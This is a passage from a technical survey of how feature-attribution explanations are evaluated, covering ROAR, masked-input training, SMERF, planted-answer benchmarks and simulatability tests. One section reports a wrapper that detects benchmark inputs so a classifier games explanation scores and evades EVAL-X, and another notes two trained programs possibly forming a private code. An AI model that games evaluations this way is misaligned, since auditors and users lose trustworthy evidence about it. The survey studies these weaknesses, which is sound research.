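They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which rated the useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though only useless features had been removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the useful ones began to disappear.

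On three collections of photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both methods compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets for 18 explainers. ROAR also rates only whole explainers rather than individual explanations, and the retrained networks are not the model that the explanations were about. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

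Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this inference can fail. In their example, the correct label is the first of two coin flips, and an explainer marks one flip or the other depending on the model. Replacing its output with a rule that always marks the first flip improves ROAR's result, because deleting that flip always removes the information that determines the label. Yet the new explanations contain no information about the model. ROAR measures how much the deleted pixels reveal about the correct label, which is a property of the data.

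The same thing happens with real images. On photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left retrained networks 71% accurate, but deleting a random rectangle of the same area left them 28% accurate. Neither deletion depends on a model, so ROAR gives better scores to explanations that mark compact areas. In a 2026 version of the paper, Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps without looking at the model or the image. This improved the results in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to stop the shape of the deleted area from revealing information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one explainer's maps brought it level with two slightly better ones.

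Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of these two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of the regions they mark.

### Infilling and training with masked inputs

Another reply is to replace the deleted words with realistic text. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a text classifier's input. They removed the same random words each time and measured how far accuracy fell, reasoning that it should fall less when the input is less strange. It fell least when they replaced the words with the mask symbol or made the network ignore the words' positions. In realistic infilling, a language model suggests replacements and the tester combines the classifier's outputs for them. This method often reduced accuracy by over ten points more than the best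 method did.

This test may be unfair to infilling. If a language model completes "a ___ film" with "dreadful", the result is natural but means something else, so a good classifier should change its output.

Hase and colleagues prefer to make masked inputs familiar to the model by training it on every text twice, once whole and once with only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. But it also reduced the accuracy lost from removing words by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method then made almost no difference.

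Many of the explanation scores got worse. LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 0.52 for the ordinary model to 0.36 for the one trained with masks. The two models are different, so some of this drop could be real. But Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get on strange inputs, where it takes little to push the model's confidence to zero or one. They say it would be a mistake to prefer the ordinary model because it seems easier to explain.

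This reply to the objection seems the most convincing, because it lets a tester score individual explanations of the model actually in use. But someone must first train the model this way, so the method doesn't help an auditor with a finished model.

Hase and colleagues also tried searching directly for explanations with high scores. Their simplest method tests random selections of words, using up to about a thousand model runs per explanation, and keeps the selection with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons.

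### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Researchers can also change the model and leave the explanation alone. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks* by wrapping an existing text classifier. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

The wrapper contains a second model, trained to recognise the kind of text it receives. The wrapper passes ordinary texts to the original classifier. If a text consists only of the words that an explanation would mark for some class, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for that class. If those words have been removed, it returns 0. The full "superb" review would still get 0.95, but the word alone would get 1 and the rest of the review 0. Sufficiency would improve from 0.10 to −0.05 and comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.95,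 the best possible values for a text that gets 0.95.

In the experiment, the explanation was always the top 10% of words. The table shows comprehensiveness before and after adding the wrapper.

| Explainer | Film reviews | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 |

The classifier's performance on ordinary texts stayed the same on both datasets. The wrapper recognised 99% of ordinary texts on average, so nearly all predictions and explanations were unchanged. Sufficiency rose much less on the film reviews, because the classifier was already very confident when given only the marked words. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, even randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 with the wrapper, while LIME reached 0.31 without it.

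This trick requires control over the model. It is therefore a threat when a company reports a high score as evidence that its own model is explainable, or when models compete on a leaderboard, but not when a researcher compares explainers on a model that nobody has tampered with. Hsia and colleagues note that the wrapper might fail if the shortened texts looked like ordinary ones, because it could no longer tell them apart.

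They also defeated EVAL-X, a scoring method designed to catch label leakage. An explainer leaks the label if, for example, it marks a full stop in every review that the model classifies as positive and a comma in all the rest. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, and measures how often it finds the right class from the marked words alone. Because the masking in training is random, a full stop should not help the evaluator find the class.

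Hsia and colleagues took the model's predicted class and marked the words in the review most typical of that class in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten such words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. They count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these explanations passed, although they contained only the predicted label and some word statistics.

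### Tests of the scores themselves

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether removal scores give consistent results when nobody is trying to cheat. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and scored four explainers on all 10,000 test images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network.

The fill colour for deleted pixels affected which method had the best deletion score. Gradient × input scored best with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP scored best with random colours.

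The order of deletion mattered more. A tester can also delete the least important pixels first, and the output should then stay high for longer if the explanation is good. This roughly reversed the ranking. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition now came out best, and gradient × input came last. The edge detector ignores the model, but it can still win this test of faithfulness to the model because it gives low importance to large plain areas, and painting over those removes little that a network needs.

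Tomsett and colleagues then borrowed a check from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether different examiners rank the same candidates in the same order. Here each image acts as an examiner and ranks the explainers. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Complete agreement gives 1 and random rankings give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge detector the highest value was 0.37, and with random fill colours as well it was 0.28.

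Low agreement between images may reflect real differences in quality, because one explainer may be better on frogs and another on trucks. Such differences can't explain the effect of the fill colour, which has nothing to do with how good an explanation is. They also don't explain why the deletion score barely agreed with a second score, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's importance. Across images, the correlation between the two scores was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the explainer.

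These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only as proof that the scores can be unreliable. They recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of these checks to test its own scores.

MetaQuantus, a framework from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023), turns such checks into a single number. It disturbs either the image or the network's weights, then recomputes the explanation and its score. The score should barely change after a small disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should change a lot after a large one, which changes the class. The final number is the average of four checks, each running from 0 to 1.

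The table shows ImageNet results for two faithfulness scores, averaged over disturbed images and disturbed networks. Pixel-Flipping is a deletion-curve score. Faithfulness Correlation changes random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total importance with the resulting change in output.

| Check | Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise leaves the scores similar | 0.52 | 0.51 |
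| Small noise leaves the ranking of explainers the same | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Large disruption changes the scores | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Large disruption makes the scores worse | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Faithfulness Correlation does very badly. The experiment ranked three explainers, and a random shuffle would leave each one in its old place a third of the time, so the metric's 0.34 is about what chance would give. It also rated explanations as worse after a large disruption only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

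The checks have weaknesses. The first averages p-values from a statistical test, and p-values average about 0.5 when two sets of numbers differ only by chance. A score that handles noise perfectly could therefore get about 0.5, making an overall result near 1 hard to reach. The last check is debatable when the disruption affects the network, because an explainer could describe a scrambled network as faithfully as a working one.

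Hedström and colleagues tested ten scores, and none came close to 1. The faithfulness scores were notably inconsistent in how they ranked explainers. But consistency is only a minimum requirement. One of the ten, which measures how widely an attribution spreads its importance over the image, ranked the explainers in exactly the same order every time under small noise, even though it does not use the model.

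Testing whether a score measures faithfulness requires explanations that are known to be right. Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce some by generating images from simple rules, but they could work out the right explanations only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to larger ones.

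## Kim et al. 2021: testing saliency maps on models whose reasoning is known

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022; first released in 2021) introduces SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework), which tests saliency maps on networks for which the right explanation is known in advance. Kim et al. label simple artificial images by a rule they choose, train a network on them, and confirm that it follows the rule. They then test whether saliency maps mark the objects that the rule uses.

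### Pointing at the expected object

SMERF is meant to improve on a popular kind of test that checks whether a saliency map marks the object a person would look for. The best-known example is the *pointing game*, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The tester picks an object in a photograph, such as a dog, and finds the highest point of the saliency map for "dog". The point counts as a hit if it lies on a dog or within 15 pixels of one, and as a miss otherwise. The score for dogs is the fraction of points that are hits, and the overall score is the average across all kinds of object.

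The game is easy when objects are large. On one standard collection of photographs, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, and the best explainer scored 85.1%. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one distracting object, the scores were 42.6% and 72.3% respectively.

A stricter version compares areas. The tester keeps the map's highest pixels, as many as the object covers, and computes *intersection-over-union* (IOU):

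$$\text{IOU}=\frac{\text{area that the marked region and the object share}}{\text{area that the two cover together}}$$

If the object covers 100 pixels and 60 of the map's top 100 fall on it, the IOU is 60/140, or 0.43. Researchers commonly count anything above 0.5 as correct, which here would require at least 67 of the top 100 to fall on the object.

Both tests assume that the network looks at the object. Kim and colleagues imagine a network that detects baseball bats. It may recognise the bat itself, or it may have learned that a picture with a hitter and a glove usually contains a bat. In the second case, a faithful map would mark the hitter and the glove and score about zero, while an unfaithful map that marked the bat would score very well. The tests are therefore least reliable when a network relies on such shortcuts, which people often use saliency maps to detect.

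The original pointing game may contain a real example of a correct map being counted as a failure. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* lists a map for a sink as a failure because it marked the tap, and explains that taps and sinks often appear together. If the network had learned to find sinks by their taps, the map was right. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the right explanation for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined" because it depends on what each network learned.

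### Building a network that follows a rule

SMERF's images are a stylised version of the bat problem. Each is 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random places on a black background. A letter, A or B, stands for the bat. A big box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4) stand for the hitter and the glove. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues call each combination a bucket, and proceed as follows:

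1. Choose a rule that turns the objects in an image into a label, 0 or 1.
2. Generate thousands of images for each bucket and label them by the rule, leaving out any bucket to which the rule gives no label.
3. Train a network on all the remaining buckets.
4. Test it on 400 or 500 new images from each bucket.
5. Run the explainers, and compare each map with the objects that the rule uses in that bucket.

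Step 4 provides evidence about the network's reasoning, which the pointing game does not. Suppose the label should be 1 whenever the big box is present. If the network is correct in every bucket, adding or removing the letter or the small box never changes its answer, so the answer cannot depend on them.

The seven rules are:

| Setting | The label is 1 if … |
|---|---|
| Simple-FR | the big box is present |
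| Simple-NR | the letter is B |
| Complex-FR | both boxes are present |
| Complex-CR1 | with the small box: the big box is also present; without it: the letter is B |
| Complex-CR2 | with the big box: the small box is also present; without it: the letter is B |
| Complex-CR3 | with the small box: the letter is B; without it: the big box is present |
| Complex-CR4 | with the big box: the letter is B; without it: the small box is present |

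A simple rule uses one object and a complex rule uses a combination. NR, FR and CR stand for no, full and conditional reliance on the boxes. In the baseball example, conditional reliance would mean looking for a glove if there is a hitter, and for the bat itself if there isn't.

On the simple rules, the networks classified every test image correctly in every bucket. On the complex rules, their accuracy was nearly always at least 95%, but it was only 90% in one bucket, so the network's reasoning is slightly less certain there.

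### Where the map puts its weight

Kim and colleagues also report IOU, but they point out that it can be high even when a map puts weight on the wrong object. In their example, every pixel of the relevant object has a weight of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object has a weight of 0.8. The top pixels all fall on the relevant object, so the IOU is a perfect 1, although about a quarter of the map's weight is on the irrelevant object.

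Their main score therefore uses the whole map. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and let $a_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$. Let $P$ be the pixels of the objects that the rule uses in this bucket, and $S$ the pixels of the other objects. Then

$$\text{PAFL}=\sum_{i\in P}a_i,\qquad \text{SAFL}=\sum_{i\in S}a_i.$$

PAFL and SAFL stand for primary and secondary attribution focus level. A map succeeds if its PAFL is above 0.5 and fails if its SAFL is higher than its PAFL. Because the two scores add up to at most 1, a successful map always has more weight on the relevant objects than on the irrelevant ones. A map with 0.4 of its weight on relevant objects, 0.2 on irrelevant ones and 0.4 on the background neither succeeds nor fails.

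Suppose both boxes matter and the letter doesn't, and a map puts 0.30 of its weight on the big box, 0.25 on the small box, 0.35 on the letter and 0.10 on the background. PAFL is 0.55 and SAFL is 0.35, so the map counts as a success. But the letter has more weight than either box, so anyone using the map to find the most important object would pick the wrong one.

PAFL also doesn't measure how a map divides its weight among the relevant objects. A map with 0.90 on the big box and nothing on the small one would score 0.90, although it leaves out half the rule.

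An object's size also affects the score. The big box has 100 pixels and the small one 16, so in an image with only the two boxes, a map that coloured both evenly would put 100/116, or 0.86, of its weight on the big box. It would easily pass the test for Simple-FR without distinguishing between the boxes. Kim and colleagues also compared the average weight per pixel. By that measure, a few explainers gave more weight to irrelevant objects than to relevant ones, even on the rule that uses only the letter.

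The threshold is still far above chance. A map with random weights would put only about 2% of them on the big box, which covers 100 of the image's 4,096 pixels.

### What the maps got right and wrong

Kim and colleagues tested 15 explainers, counting variants. These included plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

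On the simple rules, most explainers had an average PAFL above 0.5. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and two related methods. The black background may explain much of this gap. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel zero, so all the weight falls on the objects, while plain gradients can also mark the background.

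Scores also fell as irrelevant objects appeared, although the rule stayed the same. Some of the weight moved from the relevant object to the new ones. Only one explainer, a variant of DeepLIFT, succeeded on both simple rules in every bucket that contained relevant and irrelevant objects.

On the complex rules, PAFL fell for every explainer, and the averages were mostly below 0.5. Only LRP-ε, a variant of LRP, succeeded in every bucket of a complex setting, and only on Complex-FR, where the label depends on both boxes.

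In Complex-CR2, the letter decides the label if the big box is missing, and most explainers succeeded when only the small box was present. If the big box is present, the letter is irrelevant, and all the explainers did badly. Thirteen of the 15 had their lowest score in the bucket with the big box and a B, where most maps gave more weight to the letter than to the box. An explainer that favoured the letter whatever the rule would produce the same pattern.

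Part of this may be a disagreement about what counts as relevant. In that bucket the network returns 0 whatever the letter is, so Kim and colleagues count the letter as irrelevant. But if the box were removed, the letter would decide. Suppose the network returns 0.5 for a blank image, for which the rule sets no label. SHAP averages over the order in which the objects appear:

- Letter first: the letter raises the output from 0.5 to 1, then the box lowers it to 0.
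- Box first: the box lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, then the letter changes nothing.

On average, the letter contributes +0.25 and the box −0.75. A perfect SHAP explanation would therefore put a quarter of its weight, ignoring signs, on the letter and get a PAFL of 0.75. That would still be a clear success, but the explainers' lowest scores on this rule were all below 0.5, so the choice of definition can explain only part of the shortfall.

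Integrated gradients, one of the better explainers, produced maps that marked essentially every object whatever the rule, so it was hard to tell from the maps alone which rule a network followed. Kim and colleagues expect such maps to mislead practitioners, but SMERF measures whether a map is correct, and no people took part. Someone who compared many maps might still work out the rule. Studies with people would be needed to show whether good pointing scores go with better human accuracy.

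The networks for complex rules had an extra convolutional layer because smaller ones could not learn the rules well enough. Scores fell in the same way with AlexNet and VGG16, two larger standard networks, so the extra layer is unlikely to explain the drop. Kim and colleagues also trained networks to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the image. This improved the scores of plain gradients and SmoothGrad on simple rules, but every explainer still did worse on complex ones.

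### Would real images be harder?

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with random noise, and later with photographs of baseball stadiums. Scores fell both times. With the stadiums, every explainer scored far below 0.5 in its worst bucket, even on the simple rules. Kim and colleagues conclude that SMERF gives roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on how well an explainer would do in more complicated real situations.

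A later experiment supports them. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it was on half of each, and in a third no training image had it.

The networks that could use the watermark as a clue did so, since their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs. The saliency maps hardly reflected this reliance. Whether a watermark was visible in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how much weight the maps gave the watermark's area, depending on the explainer, while only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been a useful clue or equally common on both animals. Even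 networks that had never seen a watermark in training produced maps that emphasised it.

Clark and colleagues warn that planted objects may raise benchmark scores just by standing out, and white shapes on black stand out very strongly. Of the five explainers they tested, LRP-ε, SMERF's one exception, produced the maps that depended most on whether the watermark was visible.

Other evidence suggests that realism matters less. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* benchmark from computer-drawn birds. Using real photographs as backgrounds and adding texture to the birds barely changed their results, because the networks learned to ignore the additions.

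Toy images can also make a task harder for some explainers. Grad-CAM, one of the 15 in SMERF, usually works from a network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid. In the networks for complex rules, that grid would have about 4 by 4 cells, each covering 256 pixels. Even if the big box lay entirely inside one cell and the map marked only that cell, the box would get 100/256, or 0.39, of the weight. The coarse grid would not cause this problem for a large object in a real photograph.

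The upper bound is therefore a reasonable guess for most explainers, but Kim and colleagues have not shown that it always holds. No one knows how often real networks follow rules as complex as theirs, either. SMERF gives stronger evidence against an explainer than for one, because missing a white box on a black background is hard to excuse.

### Other ways to plant the answer

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered real photographs so that they would know what a network relied on to classify them. They took pairs of similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then changed the images with one of the new labels, for example by blurring them or adding a watermark. The birds themselves no longer helped to predict the label, so a network that was over 95% accurate must have relied almost entirely on the change.

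Kim et al. scored each map by the share of its weight inside the area that the change affected, the same idea as PAFL. SHAP scored highest, averaging 69%. But the affected area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A network with attention was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

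Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a network can use the *absence* of something. If only positive images have a watermark, its absence is a good reason to answer "negative", and the correct map would mark the place where it would have been. They therefore count that place as relevant in both classes. The explainers they tested often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when it was missing. SMERF has a related gap when a rule requires both boxes and only the big one is present. The label is 0 because the small box is missing, but when positions are random, there is no particular place to mark. Kim and colleagues list no relevant object for such images, so PAFL does not cover them.

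Another option is to choose models whose reasoning can be read from their formulas. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used models that add up separate terms. For example, if $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ in $x_1^2+3x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes 4 and $x_2$ contributes 3. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) argues that all other approaches, such as using human annotations or specially built data, define the right answer subjectively or indirectly.

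Carmichael and Scheirer measured error by the angle between the true contributions and the explained ones, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. On one model of Boston house prices, SHAP's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.709. Across about 2,000 artificial models, errors grew with the number of features and the interactions between them.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether explainers that predict the model's output well identify the right contributions. The rank correlation between accuracy on the output and accuracy on the contributions ranged from 1.0 on one model to 0.2 on another. This supports Burger's finding that good neighbourhood fidelity does not establish which features matter. Carmichael and Scheirer accept that their framework can expose a bad explainer but cannot prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

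SHAP succeeds here partly because the model adds its terms. The order in which features appear then makes no difference, so averaging over orders, as SHAP does, recovers each term almost exactly. Plain gradients have a similar advantage in a more recent benchmark, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). For tables of numbers, it defines a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature drops by 0.01, which is very nearly the gradient. Plain gradients scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the truth, while LIME scored 0.56.

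For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted a method from *FunnyBirds*, in which Hesse and colleagues redraw a bird without a part, such as its beak, and count the drop in the network's output as that part's true importance. Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training data, much as Hase and colleagues did with masked texts. The method assumes that each part affects the output independently, which Hesse and colleagues admit is a simplification. On silhouettes of the birds, the best similarity score was 0.38. On a second measure, LIME did best and plain gradients were no better than chance. None of the nine explainers did well on all three types of data (images, tables and time series). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see such benchmarks as a complement to tests in real applications, since artificial data may lack the complexity of real data.

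Some benchmarks define the right answer by which inputs are related to the label in the data, instead of which inputs the model uses, and these can differ. Suppose one input is signal plus noise and a second is the same noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so it depends on the second input even though that input has no connection with the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

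*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) counts weight that an explainer puts on suppressors as an error. Its images contain four-block shapes, as in Tetris, on noisy backgrounds. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, which creates suppressors, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of the 16 explainers on two of the four tasks. Most of the explainers therefore did poorly at showing which pixels relate to the label in those tasks. This is weaker evidence that they were unfaithful to the network, because an explainer that marks a suppressor may be describing the network correctly.

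*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) still uses these images, along with brain scans that contain artificial lesions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places coloured shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) criticizes many benchmarks for leaving out realistic links between an object and its background, such as lighting that affects both. The criticism also applies to SMERF, whose black background contains no information about the objects.

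Zhou and colleagues suggest that before analysing a real model, developers train models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and check that their chosen explainer marks those features. This use of planted answers depends less on results from toy tasks holding for real ones.

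## Pruthi et al. 2022: does the explanation help a student imitate the model?

Pruthi and colleagues score an explanation by how much it helps a learner predict the explained model's outputs. The learner is a second model that stands in for a person. Even a saliency map that marks exactly the right objects can leave a person unable to predict what the network will do with the next image.

### Predicting an admissions committee

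Pruthi et al. use graduate admissions as an illustration. Applicants don't know the committee's criteria, but they can study past applications and decisions, look for a pattern, and try to predict the decisions on new applications. If the committee had also given informative reasons for its past decisions, applicants who studied them should predict better. A reason like "We received far too many applications" contains no information about the criteria, so it should not improve the predictions.

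The committee is the *teacher*, the model being explained, and the applicant is the *student*. If $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's output on input $x$ and $f_S(x)$ is the student's prediction of it, the *simulation accuracy* is

$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\bigr],$$

the share of new inputs on which the two agree. Pruthi's team trains the same student twice, once on inputs and teacher outputs alone ($f_{S,D}$) and once with explanations added ($f_{S,E}$). The value of the explanations is the gain,

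$$A(f_{S,E},f_T)-A(f_{S,D},f_T).$$

If the student matches the teacher on 70 of 100 new decisions without explanations and 78 with them, the gain is 8 points. The true labels aren't used, so the student gets credit for reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

### Why the student takes the test without explanations

The student receives explanations only during training, which prevents label leakage, where explanations give away the teacher's output without showing the reasons for it. For example, explanations could mark the first 10% of the words in every review the teacher labels positive and the next 10% in every review it labels negative. A student given these marks on a new review could work out the teacher's label from their position alone. When new reviews come without marks, the student can't use this code to predict the label.

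*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) does supply explanations at test time. Its explainer picks a few words from a text, and a simple linear classifier, the "layperson", predicts the model's output from those words alone. On film reviews, the layperson matched the model 93.1% of the time when given the ten words with the most attention, compared with 86.3% for gradient × input and 67.3% for random words.

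Pruthi and colleagues aren't quite right that the code based on position would get a perfect score on this test, because the layperson receives an unordered set of words and can't tell where they appeared. But a code made of words, such as the one with full stops and commas, would work.

Treviso and Martins trained an explainer program and a layperson program together, and tried to stop them from developing a private code. They banned very common words and, by the end of training, hid the model's output from the explainer 80% of the time. This seems to have worked on film reviews, where people who saw the explainer's chosen words matched the model 96.75% of the time. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the layperson program matched the model 93.5% of the time but people did so only 58% of the time, so the two programs may have developed a private code there.

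Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also keep the explanation at test time, but try to correct for leakage. Their explanations are sentences written by a language model or a person. A second model, the simulator, guesses the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator guesses right from the explanation alone. Let $g_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation to input $i$ turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With $n_0$ explanations that don't leak and $n_1$ that do, the leakage-adjusted score is

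$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}\sum_{\text{not leaking}}g_i+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}}g_i\right).$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy from 75% to 95%. The other 20 lower it from 70% to 60%. The plain average gain is 14 points, but LAS is (20 − 10)/2 = 5. Hase and colleagues don't treat leaking as a fault, because a good reason often reveals the conclusion. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

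This formula works poorly for a perfect code. If every explanation leaks, $n_0$ is zero and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the remaining example gets half the weight. If the code then raises accuracy from 75% to 100% on the leaking examples and doesn't change the guess on the remaining one, LAS is 12.5 points, not far below the 14.7 that human explanations scored on a set of commonsense questions.

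The evidence that LAS tracks human performance is modest. Hase and two colleagues took the simulator model's place on 600 examples. Their results had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the model's on whether an explanation leaked, but only 0.29 on $g_i$. Crowdworkers' ratings barely followed LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was leakage.

Withholding the explanation at test time avoids all these problems, but not everyone does this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares models trained with and without explanations, much as Pruthi's team does, but also supplies the explanations at test time.

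### How a model learns from highlighted words

A student model needs a training procedure that uses the explanations, whereas people can learn from them by reading. Pruthi and colleagues try two procedures.

*Attention regularisation* pushes the student's attention towards the highlighted words. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\sum_j \alpha^{\text{exp}}_j\log\frac{\alpha^{\text{exp}}_j}{\alpha^{\text{student}}_j},$$

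where $\alpha^{\text{student}}_j$ is the student's attention to word $j$, $\alpha^{\text{exp}}$ divides its weight equally among the highlighted words (with almost nothing elsewhere), and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the explanation highlights "slow" and "poorly", each gets 0.5. A student that gives each of them 0.1 of its attention pays a penalty of about 1.61λ, and one that gives each 0.4 pays about 0.22λ.

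*Multitask learning* also trains the student to predict which words the explanation highlights. Both tasks use the same internal representation of the text, so learning to predict the highlights may also improve the student's main predictions. This method also works for a student with no attention layer.

Pruthi et al. first used human explanations, to check that these procedures can extract anything from a good explanation. In a collection of film reviews, people had highlighted the passages that would encourage someone to see the film or discourage them from seeing it. The student was BERT, a pretrained language model, and it had to predict the human labels.

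| Training reviews | No explanations | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

With attention regularisation, a student trained on 600 highlighted reviews did slightly better than one trained on 1,200 plain reviews. The researchers then removed highlights at random, in steps from none to all of them. The student's accuracy tended to fall as more highlights were removed (correlation −0.72). This is reassuring, but the test covers only explanations with missing words, and a more common worry is explanations that mark the wrong words.

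Explanations also helped with question answering, where they linked phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "mabel" in a question and "Mabel Pines" in the passage. When the teacher was itself a model, the best method raised the student's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the teacher's answers, by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and 2.9 with 4,000. The benefit disappeared with 16,000. Explanations seem to partly substitute for more data, which is one reason to test several training sizes.

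### Seven explainers on film reviews

In the main comparison, the teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each explainer highlighted its top 10% of words, so every student received the same amount of highlighting. The table gives simulation accuracy for four of the set-ups. A BiLSTM is an older, smaller network that processes a text in both directions.

| Explanations | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation, 1,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 |
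|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
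| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

For both BERT students, attention did best, integrated gradients came second, and LIME made almost no difference. The trivial code substantially hurt performance under attention regularisation, probably because it directed the student's attention to the opening of each review, where there may be little to learn.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations never beat the control without explanations, but the last column is an exception. The BiLSTM without attention reached 71.1 with no explanations, 75.8 with random words and 77.4 with the code, slightly ahead of LIME. Any second task seems to help this student when data are scarce, so random words are a fairer baseline for it. Using that baseline reduces attention's gain from 7.0 points to 2.3 and LIME's from 6.0 to 1.3. With 8,000 reviews, the problem mostly disappears (85.1 with no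 explanations, 85.7 with the code).

### Does the ranking depend on the student?

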